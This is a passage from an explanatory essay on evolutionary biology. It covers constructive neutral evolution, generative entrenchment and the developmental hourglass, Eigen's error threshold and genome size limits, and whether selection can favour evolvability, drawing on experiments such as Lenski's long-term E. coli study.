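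The ancestral protein could occupy any position in the ring that Vma3 or Vma11 occupies today. After the duplication, each copy lost a surface it needed to bind some of its neighbours, so each now fits only in certain positions. Finnigan and colleagues reproduced these losses by putting one historical mutation from each lineage into the ancestral protein. Those two mutations were enough to make the third part necessary. This is the process that Force and colleagues proposed, except that the copies lost binding surfaces instead of control regions.

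The experiments revealed no new function in the three-part ring. Doolittle (2012) notes in *A ratchet for protein complexity* that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage, but considers it more reasonable to assume there was none. Other proteins did benefit from extra parts. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, the first pairing of proteins in the evolution of vertebrate haemoglobin may have brought no benefit, but the later change from two parts to four immediately improved its function.

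Similar changes to the pump may have happened many times. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the one in fungi. This suggests that the change happens easily, though the repetition could also mean that the change has an advantage researchers have not found.

The extra part makes the yeast slightly more vulnerable, because a mutation in any of three genes, instead of two, can now stop the ring from forming. The change is also hard to undo. Yeast could return to a two-part ring only if Vma3 or Vma11 regained the surface it had lost, and selection would not favour that while the other protein still provides it.

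## Do genes that act early in development freeze body plans?

The yeast pump cannot easily lose one of its three ring proteins, because each now depends on the others. Similar dependence may also explain why animal body plans have changed so little in 500 million years. Later steps in an embryo's development build on earlier ones, so a mutation that alters an early step could disrupt everything that follows. Yet some of the earliest steps differ greatly even between closely related species.

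### Burden and generative entrenchment

In the 1970s the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl used the word "burden" for the number of features or developmental steps that depend on a given feature. Schmitt (2026), in *Form and Law*, explains that Riedl expected features with a higher burden to stay fixed for longer. Riedl even proposed a formula:

*F* ≈ 10⁶ × *B*^(2/3)

Here *F* is the time a feature stays fixed and *B* is its burden. A feature with a thousand times the burden should therefore stay fixed a hundred times as long. Riedl plotted published data along this line, but the relation is weak evidence that burden prevents change. Old features have had more time to acquire other features that depend on them, so age and burden would rise together even if burden had no effect.

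The philosopher William Wimsatt independently developed a similar idea, which he called generative entrenchment. According to *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment*, earlier events in development have more numerous and more serious effects on what comes later, so they are harder to change. Schank and Wimsatt (1987) explored the idea in *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution*, using computer simulations inspired by Kauffman's work.

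A toy calculation shows how a gene could become harder to change as more parts depend on it. Suppose each dependent part has a 0.95 probability of tolerating a certain change to the gene, independently of the others. With 5 dependent parts, the probability that the organism tolerates the change is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With 50, it is about 0.08, which would slow the gene's evolution without stopping it, because a lineage produces many mutations over millions of years. With 500, it falls to about one in 140 billion, and the gene is practically frozen.

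The result depends heavily on the size of the change. If a smaller mutation has a 0.999 probability of leaving each part working, an organism with 500 dependent parts tolerates it 61 percent of the time. Entrenchment should therefore block large changes to a gene long before it blocks small ones.

Riedl also saw that dependence can make improvement easier. Altenberg (2015), in *The Role of Gene Origin in the Evolution of Evolvability*, recounts Riedl's example of two genes that must change together before an organism benefits. If each mutation has a one in a million chance, the chance of both occurring together is one in a trillion. If a single control gene governs both, one mutation can change them together, which is a million times more likely. Similarly, because an animal's left and right legs share genes, one mutation can improve both.

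### Old body plans and conserved circuits

Zoologists divide animals into a few dozen phyla, such as arthropods, molluscs and chordates (the phylum that includes vertebrates), each with its own body plan. Davidson and Erwin (2006) point out in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* that nearly all of these plans existed by the Early Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago. Fossils from Chengjiang in China already include recognisable arthropods and chordates. Evolution has since produced insects and four-legged vertebrates, but almost no new body parts of the kind that distinguish one phylum from another.

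Davidson and Erwin attribute this to the structure of the gene networks that control development. Genes at the edge of a network build finished products, such as muscle and skin. They don't regulate other genes, so they can change with few side effects. Small circuits deeper in the network, which Davidson and Erwin call kernels, each mark out the region of the embryo where a particular body part will form. The genes in a kernel regulate one another so closely that the loss of any one is likely to prevent the body part from forming. Davidson and Erwin argue that once evolution had assembled the kernels, they could "not be disassembled or basically rewired, only built on to".

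Their best example is a circuit of six genes that starts the formation of the gut in both sea urchins and starfish. The connections within the circuit have stayed the same since the last common ancestor of these animals, about half a billion years ago, while the connections around it have changed. Their other main example, a heart circuit common to flies and vertebrates, is less certain because they assembled it from many separate studies and marked some of its interactions as only possible.

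Coyne (2006), in *Comment on "Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans"*, objected that natural selection adequately explains the origin of phyla, without special processes involving large mutations. Erwin and Davidson (2006), in *Response to Comment on "Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans"*, replied that they had not proposed such mutations. In their original paper, kernels form by the same processes as the rest of the network and only afterwards restrict further change.

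The shared gut circuit is good evidence that some circuits rarely change, but it does not show that they cannot change. Selection could also preserve a circuit for half a billion years because it works well and the animals still need what it does.

### The developmental hourglass

*Convergent occurrence of the developmental hourglass in plant and animal embryogenesis?* reports that the first stages of embryonic development can differ greatly within a phylum, for example among insects, nematodes or vertebrates. The embryos become most alike in the middle of development and then diverge again. If the earliest genes were the most entrenched, we would expect embryos of related species to be most alike at the very beginning. Biologists call the observed pattern the developmental hourglass and its narrow waist the phylotypic stage. By that stage the main body parts are in position but do not yet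 have their final form.

Kalinka, Varga and colleagues (2010), in *Gene expression divergence recapitulates the developmental hourglass model*, looked for an hourglass in gene activity. They measured 3,019 genes in embryos of six fruit fly species, at two-hour intervals over the first 16 hours. After correcting for differences in the speed of development, they found that gene activity varied least between species at 8 to 10 hours, the phylotypic stage of arthropods. Genes involved in development followed this pattern most closely, while genes for immunity and some kinds of metabolism did not follow it.

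Domazet-Lošo and Tautz (2010), in *A phylogenetically based transcriptome age index mirrors ontogenetic divergence patterns*, used the ages of genes instead. They ranked zebrafish genes by when they first appeared in evolution, with low ranks for the oldest, and calculated an index for each stage of life:

age index = (*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + …)

Here *p* is a gene's age rank and *e* is its activity at that stage. The index was lowest at the phylotypic stage, so the genes active then were the oldest overall. Data from flies and nematodes gave similar results.

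This index is sensitive to a few very active genes. In *The Hourglass and the Early Conservation Models*, Piasecka, Lichocki and colleagues (2013) note that the activity measurements differed by up to five orders of magnitude. One gene with a measurement of 100,000 outweighs a thousand genes with measurements of 50. Taking the logarithm of activity, which is standard for such data, reduces that gene's weight to only about three times that of one of the others. When Piasecka and colleagues did this, the hourglass disappeared and the oldest genes were most active early in development.

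They then grouped zebrafish genes by the stage at which they were especially active, and compared several properties of the groups:

| Property | Stage with the most conserved or oldest genes |
|---|---|
| DNA that controls regulatory genes | Middle of embryonic development |
| Protein sequence | No clear difference among embryonic stages |
| Age of genes | Early |
| Resistance to gene duplication and new genes | Early |

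The hourglass therefore seems real for gene regulation but not for every kind of genetic change. In *The hourglass model of evolutionary conservation during embryogenesis extends to developmental enhancers*, Liu, Viales and colleagues (2021) also found it in two distantly related fruit flies, where the stretches of DNA that control gene activity were most conserved at the phylotypic stage. But the pattern doesn't extend to all of development. According to *Temporal Dynamics of Gene Expression During Metamorphosis in Two Distant Drosophila Species*, gene activity during a fly's metamorphosis is most conserved near the start.

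### Why the middle might change least

In 1996 the biologist Rudolf Raff proposed that the parts of an embryo interact most in the middle of development, so mutations that act then do the most harm. Entrenchment would then explain the hourglass, provided that burden depends on interactions and not just on timing. Kalinka and colleagues considered their results consistent with Raff's proposal, but they measured gene activity, not interactions. In 2010 Comte and colleagues looked for molecular evidence of the extra interactions and found none.

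*An explanatory evo-devo model for the developmental hourglass* shows that an hourglass can also emerge in simulated gene networks without a special burst of interactions. This mainly requires regulatory genes to have increasingly specific functions as development proceeds.

Liu, Frochaux and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-embryo gene expression variability recapitulates the hourglass pattern of evo-devo*, measured gene activity in genetically identical fruit fly embryos and found that even these differed least in the middle of development. They suggest that gene activity at that stage may be better protected from disturbances of every kind, including mutations. Species would then stay alike because mutations at this stage have too little effect, rather than because they do too much damage, as Raff proposed. Both could be true, since selection against harmful changes may have favoured the protection.

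The environment may also matter. A statement from the Ruđer Bošković Institute, *Nature Cover Article by Dr. Tomislav Domazet-Loššo* (2010), mentions the possibility that embryos in the middle of development are the most sheltered from the outside world and so have the least need to adapt. Uchida, Shigenobu and colleagues (2022) say in *Potential contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation* that the cause is still debated.

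### Early steps that changed anyway

The fruit fly gene *bicoid* is an exception to the idea that the first steps of development are frozen. A mother fly deposits the gene's RNA at the end of the egg that becomes the head. The resulting protein is most concentrated there and thins out towards the tail, and this gradient switches on genes such as *hunchback* in the right places. An embryo without *bicoid* forms tail structures where its head should be. Because so much of later development depends on *bicoid*, it should be among the most entrenched genes in the fly.

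Yet *bicoid* evolved recently and is found only in some flies. It arose when an older gene with a different function was duplicated, and beetles form their heads without it. Later genes need a signal that distinguishes head from tail, but it doesn't have to come from a particular gene, which is probably why a new gene can take over the role. If the new gene supplies the signal while the old one still works, evolution can replace the first step without a stage at which the embryo fails.

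Sea urchins added a new gene, *pmar1*, near the start of development too. *Systematic comparison of sea urchin and sea star developmental gene regulatory networks* (Cary, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) maps the network that forms the gut and nearby tissues in a sea star, which lacks *pmar1*, and compares it with the sea urchin's. In sea urchins, *pmar1* acts in a few cells at one end of the embryo, where it turns off *hesC*, a gene that would otherwise block the signal Delta. Those cells then send Delta to their neighbours, which start to form gut and other internal tissues.

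In sea stars, the same cells express both *hesC* and Delta. Each cell's Delta signal activates *hesC* in neighbouring cells, and *hesC* then turns off Delta in those cells. Neighbouring cells therefore take on different roles, in a scattered pattern. The signal works differently in the two animals, but several of the later circuits are the same.

This result supports part of Davidson and Erwin's theory, because the kernels survived a major change around them. But some of the conserved circuits acted late in development, and one of them, which helps form the lining of the body cavity in sea stars and sea urchins, closely resembles a circuit that forms eyes in fruit flies. A circuit can evidently be conserved even when it forms different body parts in different animals, so a conserved circuit does not guarantee a conserved body plan. Cary and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the dense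 connections within these circuits cause their stability or result from it.

The Australian sea urchin *Heliocidaris erythrogramma* changed even more. Most sea urchins begin life as swimming larvae that feed. *Comparative Developmental Transcriptomics Reveals Rewiring of a Highly Conserved Gene Regulatory Network* describes the gene network that controls their early development as highly conserved among species separated by more than 50 million years. In *H. erythrogramma*, the connections in that network have changed, and the larva has no working gut. Its relative *H. tuberculata* still has a feeding larva, although the two lineages separated only about four million years ago, according to *Life cycle evolution*.

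The network could therefore change, and it probably stayed stable for so long because selection kept favouring a feeding larva. The stability ended in a lineage where selection no longer did so. When biologists fertilised *H. erythrogramma* eggs with *H. tuberculata* sperm, the hybrids grew into feeding larvae with short arms and went through a normal metamorphosis. Unlike its larva, the adult *H. erythrogramma* has kept the body plan of an ordinary sea urchin, including a gut.

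Gene networks can also change while the body plan they produce stays much the same, so a body plan can last far longer than the network behind it. *Network Evolution of Body Plans* (Fujimoto, Ishihara and Kaneko, 2008) notes that some arthropods form all their segments at once and others add them one by one. The genes involved are similar, so the difference probably lies in how they regulate one another. This resembles the neutral networks of RNA, where many sequences fold into the same shape.

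### Frozen development or filled niches?

New phyla may also have stopped appearing for ecological reasons. The first animals with a new body plan had few competitors, so even a clumsy design could survive. Once other animals had occupied most ways of life, a new design would have had to compete with established ones from the start. Davidson and Erwin allow for something like this when they write that the first animals to move, hunt and digest prey permanently altered the environment, and with it the chances that later changes would succeed.

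Mass extinctions offer a partial test, because they empty niches without removing the survivors' genetic constraints. The extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species, yet no new phylum is known to have followed. This seems to favour frozen development, but in 1987 Erwin, James Valentine and Jack Sepkoski pointed out that the survivors, though few, still lived in a wide range of ways. The seas were never again as empty as before the Cambrian, so filled niches could still explain the lack of new phyla.

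The absence of recent phyla is partly a result of how zoologists classify animals. A phylum is by definition a very old branch of the family tree. If a group of molluscs evolved a radically new body plan today, zoologists would still class it as a kind of mollusc. The lack of new phyla is therefore weaker evidence that body plans are frozen than it seems.

Palaeontologists avoid this problem by measuring disparity, the variety of body forms. They score each species on many features, such as how many limbs it has or what its skeleton is made of, and calculate how much the species differ. In 2013 Hughes, Gerber and Wills compared 98 animal groups from across the fossil record. Groups that had not been cut short by a mass extinction tended to reach their greatest disparity early in their history. Both explanations predict this, because a new group could quickly fill its niches or accumulate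 features that too many others depend on.

*A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* describes Jaroslav Flegr's theory of frozen evolution, a strong version of the second possibility. Flegr argues that as the parts of an organism become more interconnected, its lineage loses the capacity for major innovations and eventually freezes.

The history of the largest phyla doesn't fit the idea that body plans froze completely. In 2018, Deline and colleagues measured disparity across the animal kingdom and found that arthropods, chordates, molluscs and several other phyla had continued to evolve forms well outside the range seen in the Cambrian. This is compatible with Davidson and Erwin's theory, in which only the kernels are restricted and the rest of the network is free to change. But both whales and hummingbirds evolved under that restriction, so we can infer little from it about how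 much fitter a vertebrate can become.

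## Does copying error limit how large a genome can be?

A longer genome has more places for copying errors to occur, and if selection cannot remove them fast enough, a lineage loses earlier improvements. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a sequence can be before this happens. His limit is sharp in the simplest model, but it changes or disappears under other assumptions.

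### Eigen's error threshold

Eigen studied molecules that copy themselves. In the simplest version of his model, one "master" sequence makes *s* copies in the time any other sequence makes one. Copying gets each site wrong with probability *u*, so a copy of *L* sites is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. The model ignores the rare errors that turn a mutant back into the master.

For each copy that a mutant makes, the master makes *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* perfect copies of itself. If this number is above 1, the master persists. If it is below 1, the mutants replace the master, even though each of them reproduces more slowly. When *u* is small, (1 − *u*)^*L* is close to e^(−*uL*), so the master persists only if

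*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

If the master sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 230 sites when copying gets one site in 100 wrong. The limit rises to about 23,000 sites at one error in 10,000, and to about 2.3 billion at one in a billion.

The master becomes rare well before it disappears. With a tenfold advantage and a 1 percent error rate, the model gives these values:

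| Sites | Perfect copies | Master's share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 4% |
| 230 | 10% | 0 |

The master's share of the population falls smoothly, but *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* shows that in long sequences the population's average resemblance to the master drops almost abruptly at the threshold. Below the threshold, most mutants are recent descendants of the master and still resemble it. Above the threshold, nothing replenishes these mutants, and the population drifts away through the space of possible sequences.

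A greater advantage does little to raise the limit, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of *s*. At a 1 percent error rate, a sequence of 460 sites needs a hundredfold advantage, and one of 1,000 sites needs about a 23,000-fold advantage. Reducing the error rate tenfold raises the limit tenfold.

### Accurate copying needs a long genome

The first self-copying molecules had no enzymes to correct their errors. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls an error rate of 1 percent optimistic for such molecules and puts the longest sequence they could maintain at about 100 letters. This lower figure corresponds to an advantage of about 2.7 instead of 10. A gene of 100 letters could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids.

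This creates a puzzle known as Eigen's paradox. Suppose an enzyme that copies accurately needs a gene of 1,000 letters, and the error rate without the enzyme is 1 percent. With a tenfold advantage, selection can preserve that gene only if the error rate is below 0.23 percent. As *Hypercycle* explains, life seems to have needed accurate copying before it could evolve the means to copy accurately.

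One partial answer is that RNA can itself act as an enzyme, and many changes to its sequence leave its function intact. If a share *λ* of mutations are harmless, the limit on length becomes ln(*s*) / [*u*(1 − *λ*)]. In the 12-letter RNA model, *λ* was nearly one half, which would almost double the limit. At a 1 percent error rate, that is still too low for a gene of 1,000 letters.

Eigen and the chemist Peter Schuster proposed that several short sequences could share the information, with each one helping to copy the next in a cycle called a hypercycle. But selection would favour a sequence that benefited from this help without helping to copy another. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* offers another solution, which combines lethal mutations with selection in which only sequences above some cut-off reproduce.

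### Kauffman and Levin's second limit

Kauffman and Levin credited their second limit, in which mutation pulls a population off its peak, to earlier work in population genetics. Suppose an organism has *N* genes, each with a better and a worse variant, and fitness is the share of genes that have the better one. Each better variant then adds 1/*N* to fitness, so selection on any one gene weakens as the number of genes grows. But mutation still turns better variants into worse ones at the same rate *u* per gene.

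In a large population, the worse variants become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation produces them. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the standard calculation gives

share of genes with the worse variant = ½ [1 + 2*uN* − √(1 + 4*u*²*N*²)]

With a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per gene, this share is 0.1 percent for 100 genes, 1 percent for 1,000, 9 percent for 10,000 and 38 percent for 100,000. As the number of genes grows, the share approaches one half, the value for a random genome. Once an organism has more than about 300 genes, the average individual has at least one worse variant.

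Kauffman and Levin equated this result with Eigen's, but here fitness declines gradually, with no length at which selection suddenly fails. The decline also depends on dividing a fixed amount of fitness among more genes as the genome grows, the same choice of scale that produces the complexity catastrophe. If each gene's advantage did not depend on the number of genes, the share of worse variants would stay the same as the genome grew.

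Epistasis, or interaction between genes, can make it easier for a population to stay on a fitness peak. In *Average Fitness Differences on NK Landscapes*, Hordijk, Kauffman and Stadler (2019) show that the average fitness difference between neighbouring genotypes is closely tied to the landscape's ruggedness. In the NK model, a mutation gives new random fitness contributions to *K* + 1 of the *N* genes, so this difference is roughly proportional to √(*K* + 1)/*N*. With 96 genes, it is about 0.006 when each gene's contribution depends on two others and 0.033 when it depends on all the others. Interactions lower the peaks but make their sides steeper, so selection acts more strongly against mutations that move an organism off a peak.

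### The burden of harmful mutations

Even when selection keeps harmful mutations rare, they lower a population's average fitness. Biologists call this loss the mutational load. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, gives the usual approximation:

load = 1 − e^(−*U*)

Here *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and the load is the loss of fitness relative to an individual with no harmful mutations. The formula doesn't include how harmful each mutation is, because mild mutations do less damage but persist longer. At the yeast rate of about 0.006 mutations per cell division, the load is at most 0.6 percent. Many RNA viruses have about one mutation per genome copied, and if all were harmful, the load would be 63 percent.

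If accuracy per letter stays the same, the load rises with the number of letters that matter. But a heavy load doesn't mean that selection has failed, because load is measured against a mutation-free individual that may not exist. If every newborn animal had two new harmful mutations, for example, the formula would give a load of 86 percent relative to that individual. The load can be lower than the formula gives if selection mainly removes the individuals with the most mutations, since each death then removes several mutations at once.

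Drift adds another problem in small asexual populations. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may all die by chance without reproducing, and the population then cannot easily recover their genotype. When this happens repeatedly, harmful mutations accumulate, a process called Muller's ratchet. Wilke stresses that the ratchet stops in an infinite population, whereas Eigen's threshold does not depend on drift.

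### Mutation rates and genome size

In 1991 the geneticist John Drake compared mutation rates in microbes with DNA genomes, including viruses, bacteria and yeast. The rate per letter varied by a factor of thousands, but larger genomes had lower rates, so the average number of mutations per genome copy stayed near 0.003. This pattern is called Drake's rule.

*Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) derives an inverse relation between mutation rate and genome length from Eigen's threshold and presents it as the one biologists observe, but the match is weaker than it looks. At yeast's mutation rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter, a tenfold fitness advantage over mutants would allow a genome of 4.6 billion letters, almost 400 times the actual length. A 1 percent advantage would lower the limit to 20 million letters, much closer to the actual 12 million. But every mutant would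 then have to be just 1 percent less fit, however damaged it was, and losing any one of many genes kills a yeast cell. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) also warns that it is dangerous to infer a general inverse relation from the formula for maximum length, because the formula applies only when all mutants are equally fit.

Large organisms have higher mutation rates than Drake's rule would predict. The human rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, about 24 times the yeast rate, even though the human genome is more than 250 times as long. This is partly because many cell divisions separate one human generation from the next. In 2010, the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed a more general explanation, the drift-barrier hypothesis.

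Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection usually favours more accurate copying, although some bacterial lineages, called mutators, evolve higher mutation rates. Lynch argues that each improvement in accuracy prevents fewer mutations than the last and so brings a smaller benefit. On his account, once the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, drift overwhelms selection and accuracy stops improving.

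For example, suppose a better copying enzyme would raise fitness by one part in 100,000. Selection would favour it in a microbe with an effective population of 10 million, but would have hardly any effect on its spread in a mammal with an effective population of 10,000. The benefit itself is also smaller in a sexual species, because recombination soon separates the gene for the enzyme from the parts of the genome it kept free of errors.

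The hypothesis can also explain Drake's rule. In a larger genome, the same improvement in accuracy per letter prevents more harmful mutations, so selection can push the mutation rate per letter lower before reaching the barrier. Among species with similar effective population sizes, the rate per genome would stay about the same.

The hypothesis is difficult to test, partly because biologists usually estimate *N*ₑ by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. If they overestimate the mutation rate, they also underestimate *N*ₑ, which can produce part of the predicted pattern.

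If Lynch is right, large organisms copy their DNA less accurately because their populations are small, not because they have many genes. But the combination of many genes and a small population could still make gains harder to keep. If fitness were divided evenly among 20,000 genes, each would contribute 0.005 percent, which is below the drift threshold of 0.01 percent for an *N*ₑ of 10,000. Real genes contribute very unequally, so selection would maintain the important ones but not those whose contributions fall below the threshold.

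### The largest RNA viruses

RNA viruses are the best place to look for a limit on genome size, because they copy their genomes much less accurately than cells do. Most have genomes of around 10,000 letters, whereas some DNA viruses exceed 2.5 million. *The Footprint of Genome Architecture in the Largest Genome Expansion* (Lauber, Goeman and colleagues, 2013) reported that the only RNA viruses with a gene for a proofreading enzyme were nidoviruses (the group that includes the coronaviruses) with more than 20,000 letters. Every other known RNA virus with an undivided genome was smaller. The smallest nidovirus, a horse virus with 12,704 letters, lacks the enzyme, according to *Genome sizes of animal RNA viruses reflect phylogenetic constraints*.

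This pattern suggests that proofreading allowed the genomes to grow. However, Petrone, Grove and colleagues (2024), in *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism*, found an exception, a virus in a sea sponge from Sydney Harbour. It is a distant relative of the dengue virus, and its genome has 39,800 letters. They compared its sequence and the predicted shapes of its proteins with known ones and found no proofreading genes. However, the virus has several genes never seen before in an RNA virus, and one part of its protein resembled nothing in the databases, so it may correct errors in an unknown way.

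Even without proofreading, the virus would not necessarily exceed Eigen's limit. With a tenfold advantage, selection could maintain 39,800 letters if there were fewer than about 6 errors per 100,000 letters copied. Some RNA viruses without proofreading are at least that accurate. The discovery shows that a long RNA genome doesn't require a known proofreading enzyme, but testing the threshold would require the virus's mutation rate, which Petrone and colleagues did not measure.

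The largest known RNA genomes still belong to nidoviruses. *Giant RNA genomes* describes 76 nidovirus genomes, one of them 64,000 letters long, assembled from more than 500,000 published experiments. UBC's *New giant RNA virus discovered during mass oyster die-offs* (2025) reports another of about the same size, from a virus found in farmed oysters during a mass die-off in British Columbia. The known maximum has doubled since 2013, when it was 32,000 letters, and the present record may only reflect how far researchers have searched.

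Petrone and colleagues also cite evidence from drugs such as ribavirin and molnupiravir, which raise a virus's mutation rate and reduce its fitness. This is weaker support for Eigen's threshold than it seems, because harmful mutations can drive a population extinct without pushing it across the threshold, as Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) point out in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. A population crosses the threshold when the master no longer outproduces its mutants, but it dies out only when no genotype leaves enough surviving offspring to replace itself. A virus that makes ten copies of itself dies out if, on average, more than nine of them carry a lethal mutation, even if it has no viable mutants to compete with.

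### When the threshold moves or disappears

Eigen's sharp threshold comes from the assumption that all mutants are equally fit. Under that assumption, once a sequence has one error, further errors do no harm, so selection doesn't stop them from accumulating. If every error instead lowers fitness by the same percentage, selection acts against new errors however many a sequence already has. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes a landscape on which fitness declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, with no threshold.

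Biologists disagree about whether an error threshold can exist when some mutations are lethal. Wilke cites a proof by Günter Wagner and Krall that a threshold exists only if no genotype is lethal, and he considers a landscape without lethal genotypes unrealistic. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues that a threshold can exist even when some genotypes are lethal, and a simple case supports this view. Suppose errors at half of the sites are lethal, and errors at the other half turn the master into a mutant that reproduces a tenth as fast. Lethal errors remove the same share of offspring from the master and the mutants, so only the nonlethal errors affect which of the two wins. The maximum length therefore doubles from 230 to 460 sites at a 1 percent error rate. At that length, however, only about one in 100 copies of the master is perfect, so the population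 could easily die out before it reached the threshold.

Recombination can either protect a genome from copying errors or make it more vulnerable to them. Two parents with harmful mutations in different genes can have a child with neither mutation, which counteracts Muller's ratchet. But in Eigen's model, a master sequence that recombines with a badly damaged mutant may leave only damaged offspring. If most of the population consists of such mutants, recombination breaks up the master sequence more often than it rebuilds it, so the population reaches the error threshold at a lower error rate.

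Selection can also favour genotypes that tolerate errors. Suppose genotype A leaves ten offspring and has 100 sites where a mutation is lethal, while genotype B leaves five and has 30 such sites. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per site, A has about 9.0 surviving offspring and B has 4.9. At 2 percent, A has 1.3 and B has 2.7, so B outcompetes A. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because B sits on a lower but broader fitness peak.

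In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors. Programs that had evolved at a high mutation rate beat faster-copying ones when the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke's later review describes a similar experiment by Comas and colleagues, in which the more robust programs won even in populations of 250. The effect therefore doesn't need the very large populations that Eigen's equations assume. As of 2005, Wilke knew of no clear demonstration in an RNA virus.

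Bull and colleagues regard the error threshold as an example of the same effect, in which a fast-replicating but fragile genotype loses to slower, more robust ones. A population that crosses the threshold may therefore lose its fittest genotype but keep a working genome, if the genotypes that replace it can tolerate the errors.

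## Can natural selection favour the ability to evolve?

At high mutation rates, selection can favour genotypes that tolerate mutations, because they leave more working offspring in every generation. Evolvability is harder to explain because, as with modularity, selection cannot favour a variant for benefits that only its carrier's distant descendants will receive. If the variant reduces its carrier's fitness even slightly, it should disappear.

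Biologists have proposed three ways around this difficulty. Evolvability may be a by-product of random drift or of traits that are useful for other reasons. A variant that makes helpful mutations more likely may spread along with those mutations, a process called hitchhiking. Or lineages may compete, with more evolvable ones replacing those that adapt too slowly to survive.

### Evolvability as a by-product

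In Altenberg's simulations, genes with few side effects spread because they were immediately beneficial, and evolvability rose as a by-product. Experiments on proteins show something similar. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes one in which researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. The strong selection had produced proteins that folded better and tolerated more mutations, so they reached the new colour sooner. Good folding is useful in itself, so selection for evolvability isn't needed to explain this gain.

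In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue from simulations that evolvability might increase even without pressure to adapt. If some lineages produce new phenotypes more readily than others and pass on this tendency, they will spread by chance through a wider range of phenotypes. They are also more likely to be the first to reach an empty niche, where their descendants can multiply.

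Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, criticises biologists for explaining almost every feature of life as an adaptation. He traces the origins of many features, from gene structure to new traits, to nonadaptive processes. According to Draghi and Wagner (2008), in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, he also objected that selection could favour evolvability only through competition between groups. Biologists usually expect such competition to be much weaker than competition between individuals.

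Another objection, from Sniegowski and Murphy in 2006, is that recombination separates a variant from the helpful mutations it produces. If the two are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits the mutation has only a 50 percent chance of also inheriting the variant. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand copies of the mutation still has the original variant with it. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage takes many hundreds of generations to spread, so the variant gains almost nothing. Sniegowski and Murphy allowed for exceptions, such as stretches of DNA that raise the mutation rate only in nearby DNA.

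### Mutators in Lenski's bacteria

Hitchhiking is easiest to see in bacteria that don't recombine. The biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and kept them on a limited supply of food. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that these strictly asexual populations have adapted for more than 73,000 generations. Six of the 12 became mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Their mutation rates rose because earlier mutations had damaged their systems for preventing or repairing DNA errors.

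Mutators, which are cells with a damaged repair gene, could take over a population even if their higher mutation rate brings no immediate benefit. Suppose one cell in 10,000 is a mutator. These cells produce about 1 percent of all helpful mutations, so there is a 1 percent chance that the next mutation to spread through the whole population will arise in one of them. If it does, every cell will inherit the damaged repair gene too. After 70 mutations have spread this way, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of them arose in a mutator.

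Mutators also produce more harmful mutations. A mutator with 100 times the typical microbial rate of 0.003 mutations per genome copy averages 0.3 mutations per copy. If a tenth of those are harmful, the population loses about 3 percent of its fitness. This loss continues even when few helpful mutations remain to be found, which may be why most of the mutator populations later evolved lower mutation rates.

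A mutator is evolvable only in a crude sense, because it produces more mutations without raising the proportion that are beneficial. We can therefore learn little from its spread about whether selection can improve the genotype–phenotype map.

### Winners that started behind

Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, found a difference in evolvability that was not caused by the mutation rate. They revived bacteria that Lenski's group had frozen from one population after 500 generations, when several lineages were still competing. They already knew that the lineage with certain mutations in the *topA* and *rbs* genes would take over within another 1,000 generations. They chose two clones from this lineage and two from lineages that later died out.

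All four clones were fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

Woods and colleagues tested whether the winners had just been lucky by replaying the evolution of both winners and losers. They started ten populations from each of the four clones and let them evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the lineages had coexisted in the original population. They then took one cell from each population and had the winners' descendants compete with the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants were now about 2.1 percent fitter on average, although they did not win every contest.

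The first helpful mutation to spread was only 1.8 percentage points more beneficial in the winners than in the losers, so the winners needed several mutations to catch up. Their mutation rate was no higher. Four sequenced descendants of the winners had gained 16 mutations, and four descendants of the losers had gained 15. But 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners had mutations in the gene *spoT*, compared with none of the 20 descended from losers.

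Woods and colleagues traced this difference to epistasis. A *spoT* mutation was highly beneficial in the ancestor and equally so in bacteria with the winners' *topA* mutation. The losers had a different *topA* mutation, which changed the neighbouring amino acid, and with it the *spoT* mutation had little or no benefit. The mutations that gave the losers their early lead had closed off at least one route to further improvement.

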